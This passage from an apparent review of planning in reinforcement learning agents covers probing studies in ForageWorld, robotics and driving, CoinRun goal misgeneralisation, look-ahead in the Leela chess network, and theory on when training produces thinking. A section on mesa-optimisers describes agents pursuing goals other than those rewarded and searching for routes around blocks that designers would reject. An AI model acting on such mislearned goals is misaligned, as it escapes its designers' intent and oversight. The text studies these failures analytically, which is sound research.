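*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) studies agents in ForageWorld, where memory matters more. The world is a grid of 96×96 squares, and the agent sees only the 9×11 area around itself. It has to find food and water, sleep, and avoid predators. Food comes from cows, which live in scattered patches that run out as the agent eats and refill slowly. When the agent dies, it starts again in a world with a different layout.

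The agent was a recurrent network with 512 memory units, trained by PPO with γ = 0.99. It earned 0.5 points per step while its health, food, water and energy were all above half, and lost 0.2 of this for each one that fell below. It received no reward for exploring. Trained agents ate about once every 95 steps, which is longer than the 69 steps over which discounting halves a reward's value.

In a new world, the agents first made widening loops out from the starting point and back, each in a new direction. After covering much of the map, they travelled fairly directly between food patches they had already found. Agents without memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner. Memory is clearly necessary, but an agent that remembers where food is could walk toward it without planning a route.

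To find out how the agents chose among patches, Simmons-Edler and colleagues looked back 50 steps from each time an agent ate. They fitted a statistical model to 7,978 such decisions, using what had happened at each patch earlier in the episode. Two factors had large effects:

- For each additional unit on the model's scale for cows seen at a patch, the odds that the agent chose it rose by about 70%.
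- For each additional unit of time since the last visit, the odds fell by about 45%.

The agents also slightly preferred patches where they had met fewer predators and where they had been less certain of their own position.

These preferences are weaker evidence of deliberate choice than they seem. The researchers identified decisions by where the agent later ate, and even an agent that wandered at random would eat more often where there were more cows. The model also left out distance, and recently visited patches are usually close, so the apparent preference for them may be a preference for short walks. There is also no evidence that the agent made its choice 50 steps in advance, because the researchers set that cut-off themselves.

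### Where the agent will be in 50 steps

Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained linear decoders to predict the agent's past and future positions from its memory. They trained each decoder on the first three quarters of an episode and tested it on the last quarter. The decoders predicted the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. Predictions of position relative to the agent's own orientation were no better than chance.

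In a later article with the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) call this a strong indicator of planning, and find it striking because the agent had no training objective for planning and no explicit world model. But they did train the agent with an extra objective, to report its current position relative to where it started. When they removed this objective, the decoding of past and future positions fell to chance.

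An agent that tracks its current position already has a lot of information about its future one. Near the eastern edge of the map, any long trip has to go west. The agents also slept for about a quarter of all steps and did not move while asleep. The chance baseline reflected only the average distance that agents travel, so it left out such regularities. A fairer baseline would have given a decoder the agent's current position and what the agent could see.

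Removing the extra objective is also a rough test of whether the agent uses the decoded information. Agents trained without the objective moved in nearly the same patterns, so looping and returning to patches apparently do not depend on a position code that a linear decoder can read. These agents performed worse in large worlds but not in small ones, so tracking position may help on long trips. The test is less precise than an intervention, because an agent trained without the objective may have learned a different way to do the same thing. The patch-choice results depend on the objective in one respect, since the agent's uncertainty about its position comes from the error in the added output.

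The 2026 article also gives a planning horizon of up to hundreds of steps for revisiting patches, well beyond the range of the decoders. In the statistical model, past events at a patch predict the agent's return to it, which is evidence that the agent remembers over such periods, not that it plans over them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that planning is hard to distinguish from a simple heuristic by behaviour alone.

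### Changing the forecast

Two studies from 2026 tested whether networks outside puzzles use the information that probes find. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, examined π0.5, a robot controller that takes camera images and written instructions. It learned largely by imitation, so it is not a reinforcement learning agent, but the problem of interpreting probes is the same. They separate three claims:

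- **Weak decodability:** a probe predicts a quantity correctly in situations like those it was trained on.
- **Strong decodability:** the same probe remains correct when the experimenters change something that the quantity depends on.
- **Steerability:** changing the activations so that the probe gives a different reading changes the network's actions accordingly.

A linear probe on an early layer predicted task progress, defined as the fraction of the task still to be done, with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But when the researchers switched the instruction from putting a pear on the plate to putting an apple there, the probe's prediction hardly changed, even though the images showed the robot making no progress with the apple. The probe was apparently relying on the images alone.

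They then changed the activations as if the robot had advanced by a fifth of the task. Probes on later layers showed no change, and the robot's actions did not become more like those from later in the task. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that progress can be read from the activations but can't be steered through them. A more careful probe, trained on altered instructions, did respond to the change of fruit, though its R² was only 0.33. The failed intervention used the simpler probe, so the network might still use a representation of progress that the simpler probe missed.

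OpenAI Five's decoders meet the first of these standards. But they might well fail the others, as the robot's first probe did even though its predictions were excellent.

Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, used both an observation baseline and interventions to study driving policies in simulation, including one trained by PPO. Linear probes predicted where the policy's own car and the cars around it would be on an 8×8 grid one to four seconds later. Probes on the networks' activations predicted other cars' positions better than probes on the raw input, so the networks had computed part of the prediction. In near-collisions, though, information about the dangerous car often appeared too late.

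Jeon and colleagues then edited the activations to correct wrong predictions about other cars. In one example, the policy's car was driving straight with another car alongside on its left. The probes predicted the wrong path for the other car and showed the policy's own path curving away. When they corrected the prediction for the other car, the decoded path of the policy's car straightened. Across their experiments, such corrections tended to make the decoded paths safer.

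This is stronger evidence than the Dota or ForageWorld results, because the forecast of one car's movement affected the representation of another's. However, the reported improvement is in paths read out by a probe, and a network could represent a safer path without steering along it. In the Sokoban interventions, by contrast, the agent took the new route.

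## When do learned shortcuts override look-ahead?

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, its only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained model-free agents on it with PPO. The levels varied, but the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The agents learned to cross the levels competently. When the researchers moved the coin after training, the agents generally ignored it and continued to the end of the level.

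The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new situation, the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue something other than the goal its designers rewarded. This differs from the endless healing in Pokémon Red, where the reward reinforced the unwanted behaviour. The CoinRun reward was correct, and the agents earned little reward once the coin had moved.

In training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so an agent earned the same reward whether it headed for the coin or the end. Training therefore could not favour the coin. The network learned whichever goal was easier, and moving right doesn't require recognising a coin.

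Agents went for the coin far more often in the test when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each training level taught the agent to find coins anywhere. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train in the altered levels without rewards.

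### Walls, cheese and keys

"Move right" and "go to the wall" would both explain the CoinRun agents' behaviour. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and always kept going right.

The agent's value function had learned a different shortcut from its policy, even though PPO uses the value function to train the policy. The value function gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference.

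The same researchers trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese after training, the agent still went to the top right. When they varied the cheese's position within a region of that corner during training, the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though location had become an imperfect guide.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines the activations of an agent with a similar habit. Some of the network's channels track where the cheese is. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity recorded in mazes where the cheese was elsewhere. When the inserted activity came from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the agent usually went to the top right instead, where the cheese had been in training. The agent was harder to steer towards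 places further from its path to that corner. The network evidently represented the cheese, but a learned attraction to the corner often had more influence on where the agent went.

Another of Langosco's experiments resembles the treasure hunter's world. An agent collected keys in a maze, used each one to open a chest, and was rewarded only for opening chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. In test mazes the ratio was reversed, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it even tried to reach the keys shown in its on-screen inventory.

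As with the treasure hunter, keys had gained value because they led to rewards in training, and they kept that value when they were no longer useful.

### Why skill doesn't reveal the goal

Langosco and colleagues also measured how goal-directed an agent looks. They compared two explanations of the path τ that an agent takes through a small grid:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

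p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible fixed policies d

η is the probability of each goal or policy before seeing the path. A larger p_agent means the path looks more like the pursuit of some goal than the output of an arbitrary policy. The table shows results for three ways an agent might respond to a change. A smaller negative logarithm means the explanation fits better.

| What the agent does | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that it is goal-directed |
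|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |
| Walks efficiently to the goal's old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when it starts somewhere new | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

For the agent that walks to the old position, the goal-directed explanation makes the path about e¹⁵·⁹, or 8 million, times as likely. The test therefore identifies this agent as goal-directed, and the efficient path is evidence that it can navigate, but neither shows whether its goal is the intended one. To find out which goal the agent has learned, an experimenter has to separate the intended goal from others that coincided with it in training.

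These experiments also don't show whether the agents plan their routes or follow a rule such as "move right and jump over obstacles". Chess provides a clearer case of look-ahead and shortcuts competing inside one network.

### A chess network that looks ahead

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a tree search. Its developers trained the policy network to match the output of a tree search, which uses the rules of chess as an explicit model, so the network is not a model-free agent. It can choose moves without the search, in a single pass from the board to a probability for each move. Any look-ahead must then happen inside the network, as in the Sokoban agents that form plans. But evidence of look-ahead in Leela does not show that learning from reward alone would produce it.

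Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied a 15-layer chess network. It keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares and passes information between squares through 24 attention heads in each layer. Without search, it is rated above 2600 on the website Lichess.

The researchers started from 900,000 chess puzzles, each with one winning first move. They kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one did not, since these were more likely to need look-ahead. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. The rook's move is the third, counting each player's turn as a move.

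If the network uses the later rook move to choose the knight move, its activations for h4 should affect that choice. Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to each board, such as removing a piece, that strongly affected Leela's choice but not the weaker network's. They then copied one square's activations from the changed board into the network as it processed the original board.

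Patching the third move's destination at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move, log(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce its probability p from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important other square on each board, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce p from 50% to about 37%.

One attention head, L12H12, often carries information from the third move's destination back to the first move's. Removing only that connection lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.

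Other heads follow how particular pieces move. The researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If a rook makes the third move, the rook heads could compute what it would attack from its new square. Blocking these heads from carrying information out of that square lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested.

A probe predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network. Together, the interventions and the probe are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles. They are weaker evidence about ordinary positions, because the researchers selected difficult puzzles that the network solved. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replied by moving to the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest.

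### Longer and alternative lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. Probe accuracy fell with distance. It was low for the seventh move, though still higher than on an untrained network, and Cruz suggests the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

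How far the network looked ahead also depended on the type of position. The fifth move's destination mattered most when the opponent had just captured the piece the player last moved, and least when the fifth move was to the square the opponent had just moved to. The third move showed the same pattern, so the network may use similar mechanisms at different distances. Head L12H12 was more important in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while another head was more important in longer puzzles that did not.

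Jenner and colleagues had not tested whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz tested this on 609 puzzles where the network gave two good first moves roughly equal probability. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other.

This shows that the network processes both lines, but it is weaker evidence that the network compares them. The probabilities of all moves add up to 1, so lowering the probability of one of the two leading moves tends to raise that of the other. The network could therefore score each line separately without directly comparing them. Cruz also acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

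### Solutions that disappear

A network can find the right move through look-ahead and still choose a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found this by reading out a move from every layer of the same network. For example, to see what the network would play after layer 8, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and passed the result to the part that outputs moves. This method, called the logit lens, does not require training a probe.

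The readouts formed usable chess policies. In a tournament between them, their ratings rose from 609 after the first layer to 1,082 after layer 10, 1,670 after layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network. (The layers are numbered from 0 to 14.)

But on some puzzles, an intermediate layer chose the winning move and the full network chose a different one. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using selection criteria similar to those of Jenner's team, they found 23,601 puzzles that the network solved and 8,648 that it forgot. Forgetting was less common in a broader set of 10,000 puzzles. The full network solved 88.6% of that set, and the reported results imply that it forgot roughly 450, or between 4 and 5%.

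The researchers repeated Jenner's tests on the 8,648 forgotten puzzles. The third move's destination still had an unusually large effect, and removing the single connection in L12H12 still lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of cases. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Look-ahead was therefore present in many of these puzzles, although its measured effects were somewhat smaller.

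Look-ahead may not have produced every solution that later disappeared. Removing the L12H12 connection changed the top choice in only 29.9% of the forgotten puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move was still the top choice after layer 13. In the others, different connections may have carried the look-ahead, or a simpler rule may have favoured the same move.

### A missed checkmate

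In one forgotten puzzle, Black can capture on f1 with the queen, giving check and forcing checkmate on the next move. Every other move loses. These are the probabilities that the readouts gave to six of Black's moves, in per cent:

| Black's move | Layer 0 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes on f1, check (wins) | 45.7 | 60.3 | 88.3 | 30.6 | 5.8 |
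| Queen takes on h2, check | 23.8 | 23.3 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 0.2 |
| Queen takes on g3, check | 15.0 | 6.3 | 2.3 | 11.0 | 0.2 |
| Queen retreats to c8 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.4 | 37.0 |
| Queen retreats to d7 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7.4 | 24.7 |
| Rook moves to d7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 13.3 |

The winning move ranks highest from the first layer onward, but probably not because of look-ahead. The second- and third-ranked moves at that layer are also queen captures with check, and both lose, so the early layers seem to favour captures and checks in general.

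At layer 12, the probability of the winning move jumps to 88% and that of the capture on h2 falls to 3%. L12H12 is in this layer, so information about the next move may distinguish the winning capture from the losing ones. Removing L12H12's one connection reduces the winning move's final probability from 5.8% to 1.0%.

The last two layers then shift most of the probability to quiet moves. Without search, the network retreats its queen to c8 and misses the checkmate.

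Searching just one move ahead with the network's own value estimates would have prevented the mistake. The network gives Black a 1.4% chance of winning in the original position, 99.8% after the winning capture, and 0.3% after the retreat to c8.

### Why does the network play it safe?

Of the 8,648 forgotten solutions, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Caution is a useful heuristic because giving up a queen is a bad idea in most ordinary positions.

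Sandmann and colleagues used measures from an older chess program to see what kinds of moves each layer favoured. Earlier layers put more weight on threatening the opponent, and later ones on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. To test whether this shift caused the forgetting, the researchers changed the activations at layer 13 so that the network put less weight on reducing threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

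In the broader set, the same change raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to about 92%. The network solved 519 more puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved. Random changes of similar size helped much less.

With the change, the network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Aggressive play works more often in puzzles than in ordinary games, so part of the improvement probably came from making the network more aggressive in general. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles still supports the explanation that caution had overridden many correct solutions. The researchers have not worked out exactly how the network implements this caution.

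Bad training targets might also have taught the network to reject these moves. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that generates the targets. On average, 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. The training objective would therefore have favoured the solution if these positions had come up, but they probably never did. The CoinRun agents failed for a similar reason, since the coin was at the end of every training level.

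### The effect on play

The layers that cause the forgetting also make the network much stronger overall. The full network is rated 598 points higher than the readout after layer 13, which corresponds to an expected score of about 97% against that readout under the standard rating formula. Without its last layer, the network would recover some brilliant sacrifices but lose far more games.

When Leela plays with its usual search, the search can correct the mistake. At each step it follows the move with the highest value of

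Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result found so far for the move, P is the policy network's probability for it, n is how often the search has visited it, N is the total number of visits to all moves in the position, and c controls how much the search explores. In the missed checkmate, P is 37.0% for the retreat to c8 and 5.8% for the winning capture. Before the search has visited either move, the second term is therefore 6.4 times as large for the retreat. Once the search tries the capture, Q rises and draws more visits to it.

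With enough search, the engine solved the forgotten puzzles using the final layer's probabilities, but it needed more search than with layer 13's. The final layer's probabilities did help on puzzles that the network already solved. A model-free agent has no outer search to correct its choice, so it would play the wrong move on the forgotten puzzles.

The missed checkmate complicates the definitions of planning discussed earlier. Look-ahead influences the output, since removing the connection makes the winning move even less likely, but the network still acts on the heuristic. Someone who found the look-ahead circuit and assumed it controlled the network would predict the wrong move.

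### Does it matter whether the network searches?

Taufeeque and colleagues called their Sokoban network a mesa-optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) for a trained system that searches through possible actions or plans for ones that score well on an internal objective. Training, the outer or base optimiser, selects networks that earn reward, but a network's internal objective may be something else that led to reward in training.

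A network may pursue the wrong goal without doing any search, and a mesa-optimiser, which does search, may have the right objective. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

The distinction helps predict what an agent will do in new situations. In ordinary CoinRun levels, an agent that searches for ways to reach the end behaves identically to one that follows a rule to move right. But if the only route to the end began with a long detour to the left, the searching agent would take it, while the rule-following agent would get stuck.

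Knowing an agent's objective helps predict its behaviour if the agent searches, even when it uses methods that never appeared in training. If the agent relies on heuristics, its objective is a poor guide, and a designer needs to know which features trigger which actions. Many agents may combine search and heuristics. For the chess network, a designer would also need to know when a preference for cautious moves overrides look-ahead.

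Learned shortcuts may misgeneralise as badly as a capable search that serves the wrong objective, which is the usual worry about mesa-optimisers. The CoinRun agent crossed difficult levels but ended up in the wrong place, with no evidence of search. Its policy and value function were not consistent with the same goal, so it is hard to describe the agent as optimising a single internal objective. In the chess puzzles, look-ahead often supported the correct move and the shortcut caused the error. Removing a network's ability to search would not have prevented either failure.

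The reply shows that a network can be dangerous without being a mesa-optimiser, but search still matters. Blocking the usual route may stop an agent that relies on a fixed rule, but an agent that searches can look for another. A mesa-optimiser with the right objective can also cause harm if it finds a way to achieve it that its designers would reject.

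## Under what conditions does training produce planning?

Model-free training reinforces whatever earns reward, so it does not directly favor look-ahead over a shortcut that earns as much. The Sokoban networks nevertheless learned to build plans, while the CoinRun agents earned reward by habitually moving right. Three theoretical results are relevant to this difference. They concern when an agent will choose to stop and think, what extra computation makes possible, and what a competent agent must know about its environment.

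### Thinking as an action

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, study an agent that can think for a step instead of acting. They extend the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard mathematical description of states, actions and rewards, into a thought MDP, which has a thought state τ inside the agent as well as the environment's state s. At each step the agent takes either an ordinary action or a thought action, which changes only τ. Thinking earns no reward and delays every later reward by a step.

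Suppose the treasure hunter is three steps from the treasure, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the step that reaches it. The hunter walks away from the treasure in the thought state "wander" and toward it in the thought state "seek". A thought action switches between the two states.

Walking straight to the treasure gives a return of 0.9² = 0.81, while switching to "seek" first gives 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. The optimal policy therefore walks toward the treasure in both thought states and never switches. In general, an optimal policy never spends steps on thought, because the agent could immediately do whatever it would do after k steps of thought, without multiplying its return by γᵏ. The proof assumes that rewards are never negative, since an agent could otherwise gain by thinking forever to put off a penalty. It also assumes that the agent can reach some reward from every state.

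An agent can still learn to use thought actions before it reaches that policy. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, an idealised procedure that most model-free algorithms approximate. It computes the value of the current policy, switches to the action that looks best under those values in every state, and repeats. If the hunter starts in "wander", a single step toward the treasure is worth nothing, because the hunter would then turn round and walk away. Switching to "seek" is worth 0.729, so the first update adopts the thought action.

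The advantage doesn't last. The hunter learns to collect the reward directly when it is one step from the treasure, even in "wander". In the next round, this makes it worth stepping forward from two steps away, and then from three, where stepping forward is worth 0.81 and thinking first is worth 0.729. The same happens in Hanna and Corrado's own example, a row of ten states. After one round of updates the agent thinks before it moves, after four it thinks only when it is far from the goal, and after ten it has stopped thinking.

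An update can replace an ordinary action with a thought action only if

γv(s, τ′) > v(s, τ)

where τ′ is the thought state that the thought leads to. With γ = 0.9 the new thought state has to be worth over 11% more than the old one, and with γ = 0.99 just over 1% more. If the agent starts out behaving identically in every thought state, no thought can meet this condition. The starting policy therefore decides whether learning adopts thinking at all.

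Hanna and Corrado tested this with a small transformer network in a 5×5 grid. The network first learned to imitate an agent that walked to the lower right corner after signal A and to the upper left after signal B. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it only for visiting the lower right corner and then the upper left. The network could output A and B itself, which had no effect on the grid but became part of the history it received as input.

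With the signals, the pre-trained network learned much faster than without them, and networks trained from scratch learned nothing. By the end of training, the pre-trained network with signals output A, walked to the first corner, output B and walked to the second. The pre-trained network without signals also began to learn the task, because two or three moves in one direction were enough to trigger its habit of continuing that way.

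None of this requires prediction. A thought action activates a better habit that the agent already has. Bush and colleagues require a planner to form and evaluate sequences of future actions, and nothing in the model does either. Hanna and Corrado similarly distinguish thinking as computation that the policy carries out, as in networks like the DRC, from thinking as an action that the policy selects, as in a thought MDP. Their theorem explains when an agent will learn to pause, but whether it plans during the pause depends on what its thought states compute.

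### Policies with a time limit

An agent in a thought MDP can have any policy, however hard the right action is to compute. Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption. They treat a policy as a computer program that reads a description of the state and must output an action within a time limit, which may grow with the length n of the description. They also cap the program's length.

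The Policy Hierarchy Theorem states that, for a time limit t(n), there is a task whose optimal policy runs within about t(n) steps, and on which every policy with a limit that grows more slowly than t(n)/log t(n) does arbitrarily worse. For example, if the optimal policy needs n³ steps, n² steps are too few.

The proof uses a task that no fast policy can perform perfectly. Each state contains the text of a program, followed by padding. The correct action is the opposite of what that program would output on the same state if it finished in time. A slow policy can simulate the program and choose the opposite action, but a fast policy will sometimes meet a state that contains its own text, where its action is wrong by construction.

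This is a very artificial task. Each episode lasts one step, so the difficulty does not come from long strategies. Fast policies also rarely fail. If programs could be up to 10 bits long, a policy would receive its own text in one episode out of 2,046. The loss can be arbitrarily large only because the designer may set the penalty for a wrong answer as high as necessary.

The Long Horizon Generalization Theorem extends the construction to many steps. Each correct answer removes one bit of padding, and the agent receives the reward when the padding is gone. A wrong answer ends the episode without reward. Training includes only tasks up to a fixed length, so a fast policy can match the optimal policy on them by storing all the answers in a table, but it fails on infinitely many longer tasks.

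A perfect score in training therefore can't distinguish a policy that has the general procedure from one that stores a table. However, neither theorem involves learning. A policy with plenty of time could store the same table, and the proof doesn't show that training would favor the procedure.

### Does thinking depend on pre-training?

Hanna and Corrado suggest that pre-training on many tasks may be a key ingredient for thinking to emerge. Ghugare and colleagues object that, by their first theorem, extra computation can be valuable without any pre-training and with only one task. The two papers make different assumptions about the agent:

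| | Hanna and Corrado | Ghugare and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Which policies are possible? | Any mapping from states to actions | Only those a program can compute in time |
| Who decides how much to compute? | The agent, step by step | The designer, in advance |
| What does computing cost the agent? | A step of discounting | Nothing |
| What can it add? | Access to better behaviour the agent already has | Behaviour that a faster policy cannot produce |

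Comparing the two settings resolves most of the dispute. In a thought MDP, the right action is always available without thought, so thinking helps only while the agent is still learning, and only if the agent has a better behavior to switch to. Under a time limit, the right action may be unavailable, whatever the agent has learned before. The proof that an optimal policy never thinks does not apply there, and Hanna and Corrado list agents with limited capacity as an open question. Their suggestion about pre-training was a hypothesis supported by one toy experiment, and their theorem requires only that the starting policy behave better in some thought states than in others.

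One part of their argument still holds under a time limit. If an agent has to learn from reward when to think, thinking must already improve its results some of the time, or training will make the agent think less. A designer can avoid this problem by making the agent always do the extra computation, as in the DRC.

Agents can learn to control their computation, at least in Atari games. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed agents how much computation they used and let them control when to use it. With the same amount of training computation, these agents did better on 75% of games and used a third as much computation on average. This is evidence about when agents compute, but the computation may not be planning.

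### Repeating the same computation

Ghugare and colleagues tested compulsory computation with a small recurrent network, which they trained from scratch with standard model-free algorithms. Its core is the interpolation recurrent unit (IRU). The unit takes the observation x and an internal state c, which starts at zero, and computes

f = σ(FORGET[x, tanh c])

I = tanh(INPUT[x, tanh c])

c′ = f·c + (1 − f)·I

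FORGET and INPUT are learned layers, and σ squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1. I is a proposal for the new state, and the gate f controls how much of the old state to keep. If a number in c is 0.2, the proposal is 1, and the gate is 0.9, then the new number is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28. The network repeats this update N times with the same weights before it outputs an action, so extra repeats add computation but no weights. Unlike the DRC, this network has no built-in grid, and it starts over with every observation.

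The researchers compared ten repeats of the IRU with a plain feedforward network that had about as many weights, and with a ResNet that had about five times as many and used about twice the computation. One set of tasks came from Lights Out, a puzzle in which pressing a switch flips the switches next to it and the player has to produce a target pattern. The others came from boxpick, the game with liftable boxes that Bortkiewicz and colleagues had used to test stitching. These are the success rates on the training tasks at the end of training, in per cent:

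| Task | IRU | ResNet | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights Out, 3×3 | 100.0 | 84.2 | 0.5 |
| Lights Out, 4×5 | 72.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Three boxes, to a neighbouring quarter | 99.7 | 99.7 | 60.5 |
| Four boxes, to a neighbouring quarter | 99.6 | 98.8 | 34.1 |
| Four boxes, one out of place | 95.0 | 90.6 | 73.2 |
| Four boxes, two out of place | 98.9 | 82.5 | 64.3 |

The IRU also learned faster. A tenth of the way through training, it solved 88% of the tasks that required moving four boxes to a neighbouring quarter, compared with 46% for the ResNet and 12% for the plain network.

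The time-limit theorems don't explain the gap on the larger Lights Out board. The ResNet did more computation than the IRU yet solved almost nothing. Linear algebra also solves Lights Out in a fixed number of operations for a given board size, so the ResNet may well have been able to represent a solution that training didn't find. Unlike the ResNet, the IRU applies a step repeatedly with the same weights.

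Repetition alone was not enough either. When Ghugare and colleagues replaced the IRU with a repeated ordinary residual block, most of the benefit of extra computation disappeared. An LSTM, which has gates like the IRU's but twice as many weights, did marginally better than the IRU. Gates apparently help a network benefit from many repeats, perhaps because they let it keep earlier results.

More repeats generally raised success, up to tenfold on the harder tasks, though performance often peaked at five repeats. On simulated robot tasks with recorded data, extra repeats helped considerably with moving objects and solving button puzzles, but only slightly with navigating mazes.

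The researchers also tested the networks on tasks that took more steps than any in training. In boxpick, these included the trips to the diagonally opposite quarter that standard networks had failed to make with four boxes. The IRU beat the plain network on every task and the ResNet on four. The paper gives the total number of tasks as five in one place and six in another. The IRU's lead was largest on 4×4 Lights Out, where the other networks had almost no success. This fits the second theorem's distinction between learning a general procedure and memorising a set of answers, but success rates aren't enough to determine which a network has done.

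### Better data or better learning?

A network that computes for longer might gather more useful experience, or it might learn more from the same experience. To separate these two effects, Ghugare and colleagues trained a second network on data that a first one had collected, and varied the number of repeats in each. The largest improvement came when the second network used five repeats and the collector used one. The collector performed poorly, but its data contained almost everything the second network needed.

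In the reverse arrangement, the collector used five repeats and the learner used one. This learner did worse than a one-repeat network that gathered its own data, perhaps partly because learning from another agent's experience is itself a handicap. Giving the collector more repeats improved the learner's results only marginally on training tasks and made them slightly worse on longer ones. Extra computation therefore helped mostly by letting the network learn more from its data, and little by improving exploration.

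The result was different for very deep contrastive networks, where a deep learner did badly whenever a shallow network had collected the data. The tasks may explain the difference. A weak policy that moves boxes around a small open grid still produces a wide range of arrangements, but a simulated humanoid that keeps falling over never reaches most of its maze.

### The value of compute

Ghugare and colleagues also measured when extra computation matters within an episode. Suppose an agent that uses five repeats is in state s₀. A policy with one repeat takes over for n steps and then hands control back. The value of compute is how much the agent loses by this:

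VoCₙ(s₀) = V₅(s₀) − [R₁ + γR₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₙ + γⁿV₅(sₙ)]

V₅ is the value of continuing with five repeats, R₁ to Rₙ are the rewards during the takeover, and sₙ is the state when it ends. For example, if a state has value 0.81 and γ = 0.9, a one-repeat policy that wastes a single step and ends up where it began causes a loss of 0.81 − 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.081. The loss is the full 0.81 if the one-repeat policy makes a mistake that the five-repeat policy can't repair.

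In successful attempts at moving four boxes, the loss grew with the length of the takeover. It peaked in the first half of the episode and fell toward zero once most boxes were in place. Early choices are harder, and a bad one can leave the agent in an arrangement it handles poorly. The DRC's pacing in Sokoban also occurs mostly at the start of a level. But the loss comes from comparing two different policies, so it reflects every difference between them, not just the amount of computation. The experiment didn't test a single network that could vary its own computation time.

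### Reading a model out of an agent's choices

Extra time does little to help an agent plan unless it can predict the effects of its actions. *General agents contain world models*, by Jonathan Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves that an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must encode such predictions. The proof gives a procedure for extracting them, which works like a series of bets.

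Suppose the treasure hunter's lock opens with probability p each time the hunter turns the key, and the hunter has to turn it ten times. With its first action, the hunter bets that the lock will open either at most r times or more than r times, and it reaches its goal if the bet comes true. If p = 0.7, the chance of more than six openings is 65%, so when r is 6 a competent hunter bets on "more". The chance of more than seven is only 38%, so when r is 7 it bets on "at most". An experimenter can work out from this switch alone that p lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome gives a complete model of the environment.

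Real agents make mistakes, so the theorem allows a failure rate δ. On every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If the agent can handle goals with up to n subgoals in sequence, the error in each recovered probability is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.075 when n is 100 and 0.0075 when n is 10,000. Even an agent that fails most of the time must encode an accurate model if n is large enough. The bound is weak for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the error at n = 100 could be almost five times that probability.

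The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can be optimal at every goal it has to reach with its next action without revealing anything about the probabilities.

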